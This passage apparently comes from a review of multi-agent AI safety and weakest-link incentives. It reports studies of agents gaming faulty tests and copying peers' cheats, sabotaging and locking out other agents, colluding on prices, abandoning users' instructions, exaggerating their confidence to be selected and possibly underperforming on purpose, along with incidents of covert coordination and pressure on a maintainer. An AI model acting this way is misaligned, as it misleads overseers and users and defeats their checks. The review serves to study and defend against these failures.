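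When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Later experiments, in which Vaid planted the cheats and changed one feature of the record at a time, showed that seeing a cheat caused much of the difference. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

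Agents could also start cheating without a bad example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it, so being in a team was not enough to cause cheating.

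The accepted cheat may have acted as permission, or it may have shown agents a method that worked. The effect of that one sentence supports the first explanation, since the sentence described no method. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected in the record, which supports the second.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On the other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

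Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80 per cent of the agents in the study ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The results therefore show that cheating can spread very easily, but they don't show how often a designer should expect it with other models or other kinds of work.

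### Rejections and warnings

Catching a cheat does not always stop agents that can still see it from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 planted cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. Copying of accepted cheats fell only from 96 to 68 per cent when the record added that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

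Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one the system had accepted. When the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. A note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference, so the message has to appear where agents pay attention to it.

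*Mind Viruses* (2026) also found that goals that spread between agents through ordinary persuasion did not spread to agents that had been given an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. A designer can include such a warning in every agent's instructions from the start, instead of relying on an honest member to notice the problem in time.

### When a few cheats become many

A cheating agent can influence stronger members of its group. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated an automated grader, then showed their code to agents running on other models. After seeing five submissions from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 74 per cent of new tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 73 per cent, Claude Opus 5 on 16 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 0.2 per cent.

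Several small models also almost never copied the cheat, but Hu and colleagues point out that they may have been unable to carry it out. A low rate of copying therefore does not prove good alignment.

Hu and colleagues also calculated when a small share of cheats will grow. Suppose each new agent reads k earlier submissions that passed the grader. Let θ be the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the chance that it passes after seeing none. If x is the share of cheats among passing submissions and is small, an agent sees a cheat with a probability of about kx. New cheats then make up about kxθ of all attempts and other passing work about u, so each step multiplies the share of cheats by

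R = kθ/u.

If k is 5, θ is 0.1 and u is 0.8, R is 0.63 and cheats become rarer. If harder tasks reduce u to 0.3, R is 1.67, and cheats that start at a 1 per cent share grow to about 4.6 per cent after three steps. Low capability can therefore make an alignment problem worse, because the group produces less good work to dilute the cheats.

The formula assumes that agents never start cheating on their own, which Vaid's first-round results contradict. But it helps explain what happened when Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents. Across all tasks, honest work generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, however, one kind of cheat became more common among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

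### Teams of agents that behave well alone

A team can also become less safe even if no member cheats. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model and doing the same work. The work included ten consulting projects in which profit conflicted with ethics, such as increasing a bank's income from loans to poorer households. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored better on business goals than the single agents' but 2.9 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.3 points.

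Dividing up the work seems to explain part of the gap. An agent given only the financial projections to prepare usually left ethics out, while an agent with the whole project considered it. Some team members did object, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, in effect excluding the best-behaved members from the team.

Shen and colleagues also mixed ordinary agents with agents instructed to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score, and the score rose with the share of ordinary agents. The result therefore depended on how many such agents the team had, as well as on its least aligned member.

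In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at two programming tasks from the same research. In one, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. In the other task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, with one target for total views and another for avoiding misinformation.

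Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's program scored on safety than a single agent's program. For sepsis, the safety score is the share of cases that the program caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
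| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A more capable model therefore does not reliably close the gap, and a good result on one task does not predict the result on another. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for consulting and sepsis but stayed the same for news.

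A small gap in ethics scores between a team and a single agent does not show that the team is safe. With GPT-4.1, Shen and colleagues found no clear gap in consulting because single agents already scored low.

These scores favour caution. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but cost four times the target, and it is debatable whether that would be the best decision. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, so a small gap may only reflect a different balance between two legitimate goals. That explanation is less convincing for a gap of 59 points when, according to the task description, a missed case was fatal.

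*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also objects that studies of groups define alignment in different ways and that none shows its members were perfectly aligned at the start. The experiments show that models' good behaviour when working alone did not carry over to a team. They do not show whether the team created the fault or revealed one that the model already had.

### When checking is nobody's job

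Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to leave a problem to somebody else. Suppose an agent working alone checks the finished program 90 per cent of the time, but each of eight agents in a team does so only 10 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that anyone checks is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

The team has eight possible checkers but is much less likely to check than the single agent. Each member would have to check 25 per cent of the time for the team to match the single agent.

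To measure this, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and check whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did less of all three. Some agents noticed that the program was missing sick patients but treated the problem as outside their assignment, argued that it did not need fixing or said nothing.

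Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced this difference to 4 points. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12 points to 10. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the news result. Even for sepsis, the analysis cannot prove the cause, because something else, such as general caution, might lead agents both to test more and to build safer programs.

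### A safety lead and a written specification

Several remedies did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried reviews by other programmers, by dedicated reviewers and by the manager, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also told every programmer to be responsible for the whole system, or to report every safety concern to the manager. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work, and that each agent could assume another was looking after safety, which may explain why review can fail.

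Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and free to change any file. In the other, before dividing up the work, the manager wrote a specification of what the whole system had to do to be safe, and every programmer received it along with their part of the job. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

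| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable. On the sepsis task, its average was higher than the single agent's. On the news task, it came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, where it was still 8 points short.

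The safety lead and the specification seem to work differently. A safety lead made it more likely that an agent tested the complete sepsis program and fixed what was wrong. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, but it probably made them more cautious in their own parts of the program. Making everyone responsible did not help, perhaps because it gave no particular agent the job of testing and fixing the whole program.

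In the consulting projects with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised its ethics score above the single agent's. However, all these experiments used Anthropic's models, and the agents had no hostile teammates. If misaligned, such a lead could do more damage than any other member because it can change every file. A designer should give this role to the most trustworthy agent available and have somebody outside the team check its changes.

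### Conflicts and real incidents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what can happen when agents have incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Each instruction was harmless, so checking each agent's goal separately would have found nothing wrong.

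With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the more capable models were not always better behaved. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between their versions and the losers gave way peacefully, but in doing so they abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

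Agents can also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those with no direct communication matched each other's prices through the public listings.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026, discusses three incidents with real consequences or targets:

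- OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, using a channel that nobody had intended them to have.
- During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs that should have been separate, and the model pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code.
- A hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

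The first incident resembles Vaid's results, because some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson is cautious about how far the group changed them, because agents probably found the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted agents that were easy to persuade. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves in this way, but not how often ordinary agents would join.

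The third incident differs because an agent could help without knowing what its task was for, so looking for the least aligned agent could not have revealed the harm. A monitor has to examine the tasks together to detect such a campaign.

### Why a capable misaligned member is a different problem

A weak member's mistakes are usually easier to find than a capable member's misconduct. Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 100 jobs wrong at random and an inspector checks ten of the 100 jobs. The inspector has roughly a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If a capable agent sabotages one job and does the other 99 well, the same inspection has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the sabotage. The chance is lower still if the agent can predict which jobs the inspector will check.

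Cheating can also make an agent look skilled. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a coordinating agent assigned each task to one of four programmers, partly based on how often their earlier work had passed the grader. Several of the models they tried as coordinator chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of it. A leave-one-out test that relied on the same grader would have a similar fault, because removing the cheater could make the group appear to do worse. The group might then give more work to its least aligned member, and the others would see that member's code more often.

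Extra attempts can compensate for a weak member, but they also raise the risk of accepting a cheat. Suppose an agent passes a flawed test honestly on 30 per cent of attempts and by cheating on 5 per cent. With one attempt, the group accepts a cheat on 5 per cent of jobs. If the agent can retry until it passes, up to five attempts in total, the group accepts honest results on 76 per cent of jobs and cheats on 13 per cent. Real agents may cheat more than this, because failure can itself encourage cheating. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the small model's cheat at first, but when its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated in up to 25 per cent of cases.

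Better information does not solve the problem either. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the 2026 agent incidents, points out that an agent can have its facts right, know exactly who its partners are, and still knowingly do something forbidden. Checking claims corrects mistaken beliefs, but it does not resolve a conflict between an agent's goal and its limits.

### Limiting permissions

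If all members have the same permissions, throttling limits the whole group to the permissions its least trustworthy member can safely have. Giving each member separate permissions avoids this. For example, an agent that reads unfamiliar websites doesn't need access to the company's bank account, even if another agent does.

Separate permissions protect the group only if the restricted agent cannot persuade another to act for it. In the example at the start of this section, an approver that wrongly agreed to one request in 1,000 reduced the fifth agent's harm to 0.005 per cent of jobs. If the fifth agent can persuade the approver half the time, the figure rises to 2.5 per cent. The approver should therefore see the proposed action and its likely effects, but not the other agent's arguments for it.

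Agents may also find ways to communicate outside the channels a designer gives them, as the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show. A shared folder or a public website can carry messages even if the agents have no chat channel. Limits on what each agent can do are useful because they still apply if an attempt to separate the agents fails.

### Isolating a member

Removing a misaligned member works best before the others have seen its work. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, with no cheat in view, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Isolation should therefore include removing the member's work from shared records and restarting agents that have read it.

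Studies suggest different answers about whether a group recovers by itself after a persistent minority leaves. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that a stubborn minority could push a population past a tipping point, after which it kept its new opinion even without the minority. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali (2026) tested agents that judged alerts and found that a committed minority shifted the group's decisions by a predictable amount, without creating a second position that could sustain itself. Such a group should drift back once the minority is gone. A designer can't assume this recovery, so it is safer to test the remaining agents after a removal.

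Spread also undermines defences that assume a fixed number of bad members. The filtering methods for robot swarms can tolerate a certain number of deceptive robots, but if each one can recruit others, there may be too many by the time the group needs protection. Compromise diluted a saboteur's opinion in the ranking experiments, but the group cannot rely on it when members are deciding whether to cheat on a test, because that choice has no halfway point.

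Someone outside the group should make the final decision about which member to isolate, because a group that has already drifted may see its best-behaved member as the obstacle. The consulting teams that stopped emailing their objectors illustrate this risk.

### Independent review

Review is better at blocking harmful results than at changing behaviour. Hu and colleagues asked programming agents to review their own code. This reduced cheating in every model tested, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewing agents did better, and several let through almost no cheats. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some honest solutions, and most reviewers became more lenient when they could see that the code had passed the flawed grader. A reviewer should therefore judge the work without knowing that result.

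The formula for spread shows how good a reviewer has to be. If it catches a share q of the cheats, wrongly rejects a share f of the other work, and nobody else sees what it rejects, then R becomes

kθ(1 − q)/(u(1 − f)).

In the earlier example with hard tasks, R was 1.67. A reviewer that catches 60 per cent of cheats and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of other work lowers R to 0.83, so cheats become rarer instead of more common. This calculation is too optimistic if agents can still read the rejected work. Vaid has not tested whether deleting a rejected cheat stops the spread, but suggests running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted.

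A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents may fail in the same situations. Anderson therefore recommends reviewers from a different model family. Since models from different companies also share many errors, a designer should still plant known examples of cheating and measure how many the reviewer catches.

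## Setting incentives when members have different owners

When a group's members belong to different owners, each owner decides how much to spend on its own agent. A capable agent that is loyal to its owner can still contribute little, because the owner pays the whole cost of extra effort but shares the benefit with the other owners. If the lowest contribution sets the group's result, extra effort from anyone but the lowest contributor brings no benefit.

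### Weakest-link public goods

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1983 using an imaginary island called Anarchia, as Riedl, Rohde and Strobel recount in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011). Each citizen owns a wedge-shaped piece of the island and builds a dike along its coast. The island is flat, so if the sea gets over one dike, it floods everyone. Flood protection is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. On Anarchia, the lowest dike determines how much protection everyone has.

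Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to the reliability and security of computer systems. He compares three rules that match Steiner's task types: reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), on the lowest effort (weakest link) or on the highest (best shot). Owner i's expected payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the owner's effort, cᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort, vᵢ is what a working system is worth to that owner, F is the combined effort under the rule, and P(F) is the chance that the system works.

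Suppose P(F) is 1 − e^(−F) and a working system is worth $100 to each of two owners. A unit of effort costs one owner $10 and the other $40. If each had to provide the system alone, the first would stop at a success rate of 0.9 and the second at 0.6, because further effort would cost more than it gained.

| Rule | Success rate when owners decide separately | Success rate that is best for both together |
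|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Best shot | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Weakest link | 0.60 at most | 0.75 |

Under the first two rules, the owner with low costs does all the work and the other free rides, contributing nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the owner with low costs only matches the other's effort. Varian also shows that as more owners with different costs join, a total-effort system becomes more reliable, because it depends on the lowest cost in the group, while a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because it depends on the highest.

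If all owners have the same costs and values, the highest effort each is willing to match is also best for the group. No owner then gains by doing less than the others, but each still has to believe that the others will make the effort.

### The minimum-effort game

Economists study this problem of belief with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort without knowing the others' choices and receives

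πᵢ = a × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b × eᵢ + c,

where eᵢ is the player's own effort, a is the gain from each unit of the group's lowest effort, b is the cost of each unit of the player's own effort, and c is a constant that keeps payoffs above zero. The gain a is larger than the cost b. In the best-known experiment, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, efforts ran from 1 to 7, a was 20 cents, b was 10 cents and c was 60 cents. The table gives some of the payoffs.

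| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| 5 | – | $0.90 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| 3 | – | – | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| 1 | – | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses 4, each player earns $1.00. A player who moves up to 5 pays 10 cents more without raising the minimum, and earns $0.90. A player who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents but lowers the minimum, which costs 20 cents, and also earns $0.90. Nobody gains by changing alone, so a common effort of 4 is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of every common effort from 1 to 7, although everyone earns $1.30 at 7 and only $0.70 at 1.

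High effort becomes riskier as the group grows. Suppose each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Choosing 1 always earns $0.70, while choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 if any of them does not. Choosing 7 is therefore better only if

pⁿ⁻¹ > 0.5.

In a pair, the partner has to choose 7 more than half the time, while in a group of 15, each of the others has to choose it more than 95 per cent of the time.

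Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with groups of 14 to 16 students, who could not communicate and normally learned only the lowest effort after each round. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) gives the details. The students' first choices varied widely, but 72 per cent reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the researchers then made effort free, 96 per cent reached the highest effort by the fifth round. Despite this practice at the highest level, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest within five rounds once effort cost 10 cents again.

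Pairs did much better if they stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but when partners changed every round there was no clear trend. A small group was therefore not enough by itself to produce high effort. A student with a fixed partner could also hope to influence that partner's later choices.

Crawford describes related experiments in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups of nine then settled at about the level where they had started. A designer who can choose how to score a group can therefore use the median to protect it from a single low contribution, but no one can choose how a platoon's braking limit is determined.

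### Letting players choose their partners

Riedl and colleagues tested whether exclusion could prevent the collapse. Their game had the same payoffs, in points instead of cents, and lasted 30 rounds. In half of the conditions, players also chose whom to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. Each player's payoff then depended on the lowest effort among that player and their partners, multiplied by the share of the group that the player interacted with.

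| Group size | Can players choose partners? | Average effort | Average lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 | Yes | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 | No | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 | Yes | 6.83 | 5.41 |

Partner choice raised total earnings by 45 per cent in groups of 8 and by 64 per cent in groups of 24. Each condition had only three groups of 24, but the difference between conditions was very large. The standard theory Riedl and colleagues applied had predicted the lowest effort in every condition.

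The payoffs made exclusion attractive. Suppose seven of eight players choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. A player who chose 7 earns 10 points by keeping the eighth as a partner, or six sevenths of 130, which is 111, by dropping them. The advantage is smaller when the dropped player's choice is closer to the others', and it may vanish if another weak partner remains. In 52 per cent of the cases where players dropped somebody, their own earnings fell at first.

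Players dropped partners who had worked at least as hard as they had only 0.6 per cent of the time. They dropped a partner 38.5 per cent of the time if that partner had made less effort than they had and the least of all their partners. After 72 per cent of these exclusions, the excluded player raised their effort. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships that were active fell to 59 per cent in the third round, then rose to at least 97 per cent from the eleventh round onwards. By then, players seldom needed to carry out the threat of exclusion.

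The experiment suited exclusion well because every player could see everyone's past choices and could choose a higher effort in the next round. But exclusion motivates owners to improve only what they can change. A truck owner can't fit stronger brakes mid-journey, and a small language model can't make itself more capable.

### Language-model agents in the same games

Language models often do better than people in minimum-effort games. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in ten-player games with efforts from 0 to 10. Play was close to the best outcome 64 per cent of the time, whereas people in such games usually settle on an average effort of 3 or 4. *Rationality Check!* (2025) also found that models chose efficient efforts more consistently than people did.

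These results are weaker evidence about agents with different owners, because Kumar and colleagues tested each model in games against copies of itself. A model that tended to choose high efforts therefore played with nine others that had the same tendency. Agents with different models or instructions would have more reason to doubt each other.

Success in this game also doesn't carry over to other kinds of cooperation. In Kumar and colleagues' public goods game, where players could keep their money or share it, play was close to the best outcome only 2.4 per cent of the time. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) used a game in which players' numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The models changed their numbers too often and frequently failed to improve from game to game, while people learned to change theirs less.

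Kumar and colleagues propose such games as a quick screening test, since all six of theirs take about a minute and a half. They compared the results with how well teams of the same models wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that put in more effort in the minimum-effort game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but their reports were also less complete and of lower quality, so an owner who admitted agents based only on this game could choose badly.

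### Rewarding agents by their weakest member

If one designer trains all the agents, the designer can build the weakest-link rule into their rewards. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) tried this in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group’s performance by its weakest member*, using four simulated agents that collected food on a grid and could hand it to each other. At the end, all four received the same reward, which was the average, smallest or largest amount collected.

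In one version, the agents evolved over 50,000 generations. The computer made small random changes to their control programs and copied the more successful programs more often. In the other, agents on a smaller grid learned by trial and error which actions led to rewards, over 10,000 rounds of training. Schossau and colleagues repeated each experiment 40 times.

When the four agents were copies of each other or shared one controller, rewarding the smallest amount produced about as much total food as rewarding the average, and the agents shared it more evenly. Rewarding the largest amount led one agent to collect most of the food. In a second task, where agents had to cross an intersection, rewarding the weakest again gave more even results, and the group performed better.

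The main objection to this reward is that it can waste strong members' ability. Suppose three agents can each collect 20 items and a fourth can collect only 8. If they can't share, the strong agents gain nothing by collecting more than 8, so the total could fall from 68 to 32. If they can share, they do best by collecting all 68 and taking 17 each. Schossau and colleagues' agents could share and had the same basic abilities, so the experiment did not test unequal agents that can't share, where the objection is strongest.

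A softer rule than rewarding the smallest amount would keep some reward for strong members. Schossau and colleagues suggest the harmonic mean, which gives low values extra influence. If four agents produce 20, 20, 20 and 8 items, the harmonic mean is 14.5. One more item from the weak agent would raise it by 0.77, and one more from a strong agent would raise it by 0.13. If the reward were based on the smallest amount, those increases would be 1 and 0.

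None of the three rewards depended only on an agent's own food, so the study can't show how a weakest-member reward compares with selfish training. Schossau and colleagues also leave open what happens when some agents are selfish, which is likely if their owners train them separately.

### What throttling and compensation teach owners

Throttling can remove an owner's reason to improve their own member. In the simulated platoon of five vehicles described earlier, better brakes would help only on the weakest truck, where they would raise the common limit from 5 to 5.5 m/s². Suppose this is worth $100 a year to each of the five owners and the new brakes cost $300 a year. The truck's owner would lose $200 a year by buying them, even though the group would gain $200.

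When one agent can make up for another's failure, this can lead owners to rely on somebody else's agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time if its owner pays $20 for careful work and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, and a success is worth $100 to the owner. With no backup, careful work adds $35 in expected value, more than the $20 it costs. Now suppose a second owner's agent does the same job, and a success by either agent is worth $100 to each owner. Careful work then adds only $14 if the other agent is careless and $1.75 if it is careful. Neither owner pays, and the job succeeds 84 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one careful agent. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that, for this reason, adding backups can make a system less reliable.

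If a group gives weak members easier work or extra help, owners may also understate what their agents can do. An agent that performs badly in a test might be doing so on purpose to avoid harder jobs.

### Overstating ability to avoid exclusion

Exclusion creates the opposite temptation. An agent may knowingly exaggerate its ability in order to be chosen, unlike the agents in earlier sections, which misjudge theirs by mistake. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in groups of six language-model agents, from which a coordinator selected two. Each agent rated its confidence in its contribution from 0 to 1. When selection brought a reward, agents raised their ratings by 0.218 on average, although their evidence had not changed. Of the eligible agents, 96 per cent exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff.

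Paying for accurate reports reduced the problem but did not remove it. The payment was based on the score

1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the contribution turns out to be right and 0 if it does not. An agent that exaggerates by d lowers its expected score by only d². If it believes 0.60 and the cutoff is just below 0.65, crossing the cutoff costs 0.0025, so even a small reward for selection makes exaggeration worthwhile. With this payment, agents still raised their reports by 0.070, and 52 per cent of the eligible ones crossed the cutoff.

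Zhou and colleagues' remedy deducts from each agent's payment exactly what selection is worth to it, so the agent gains only from accuracy. The coordinator can check a random tenth of the claims and multiply the accuracy payments by ten, which keeps the average payment the same but makes individual payments vary more. When agents could see the expected payoff of each possible report, the average distance between report and belief fell from 0.325 with the accuracy payment alone to 0.007 with the deduction. A more elaborate version that also charged agents for displacing better ones left a distance of 0.014, but fewer agents crossed the cutoff.

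The deduction works only if the coordinator knows what selection is worth to the owner. An owner that also expects new customers from being selected would still have a reason to exaggerate. Agents also may not respond to payments as the theory predicts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. The other model's winning bid was honest only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100.

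A group that works together repeatedly can also use reputation. In a simulation with 20 agents, *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that agents that reported their abilities truthfully and kept a good reputation received more valuable tasks.

### Admission tests and payments

With an admission test, the group relies on a measurement instead of an owner's claim. Varian analyses a similar legal rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and an owner who falls short has to pay for the other's losses if the system fails. In the example with two owners, the best standard is the effort that gives a success rate of 0.75, and both owners would choose to meet it. Making one owner pay for every failure would not work, because the other would lose nothing when the system failed and would have no reason to make the effort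 that a weakest-link system needs from both.

Meeting the standard leaves the weaker owner about $4 worse off than a success rate of 0.60 would, while the stronger owner gains about $10. If the stronger owner pays the weaker one $7, both are better off. In the platoon, the other four owners could each pay $60 towards the new brakes, which would leave every owner $40 better off. Payments should depend on measured improvement, since paying owners for being weak would encourage them to stay weak.

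An agent may also pass the test and then do less work on real jobs. Suppose its owner saves $0.20 per job by skipping a check, and the group inspects 5 per cent of jobs. The penalty must then exceed $4 to make skipping unprofitable, and must be higher if inspectors sometimes miss a skipped check. The group could collect a deposit so that an owner can't leave without paying the penalty.

Sometimes owners only need to commit in turn. Varian shows that if one owner acts first and the other sees what it did, the only equilibrium is the highest effort that both are willing to make. The first owner can safely make that effort because it knows the second will match it. Committing in turn removes the owners' doubt about each other's effort without any payment, but it doesn't raise the effort that the least willing owner will accept.

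### Fairness to excluded members

An admission test can exclude a good agent through bad luck. If a group requires 18 successes in 20 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent fails 32 per cent of the time. Allowing one retest on new tasks reduces this to 10 per cent, but it also raises an 80 per cent agent's chance of admission from 21 to 37 per cent. A longer test can make both errors less likely. With a pass mark of 85 out of 100, the better agent fails 4 per cent of the time and the weaker one passes 13 per cent of the time.

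Exclusion is also harder to justify when the owner can't correct the shortfall. Excluded players in Riedl and colleagues' experiment could return by choosing a higher effort, and nearly all did. One player in a group of 24 kept going back to lower efforts, and some of the others eventually refused to interact with that player for good. This player received an average of 5 partnership offers per round, compared with 21 for everyone else. An owner that can't afford a better agent would permanently lose income under the same treatment.

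Owners already in a group may also set the standard higher than the task requires in order to keep out competitors. An outside body could instead set the standard based on the task and publish the reason for each refusal. The group could also offer a rejected agent a smaller role. For example, a truck with weak brakes could follow the platoon at a longer distance and accept a smaller fuel saving.
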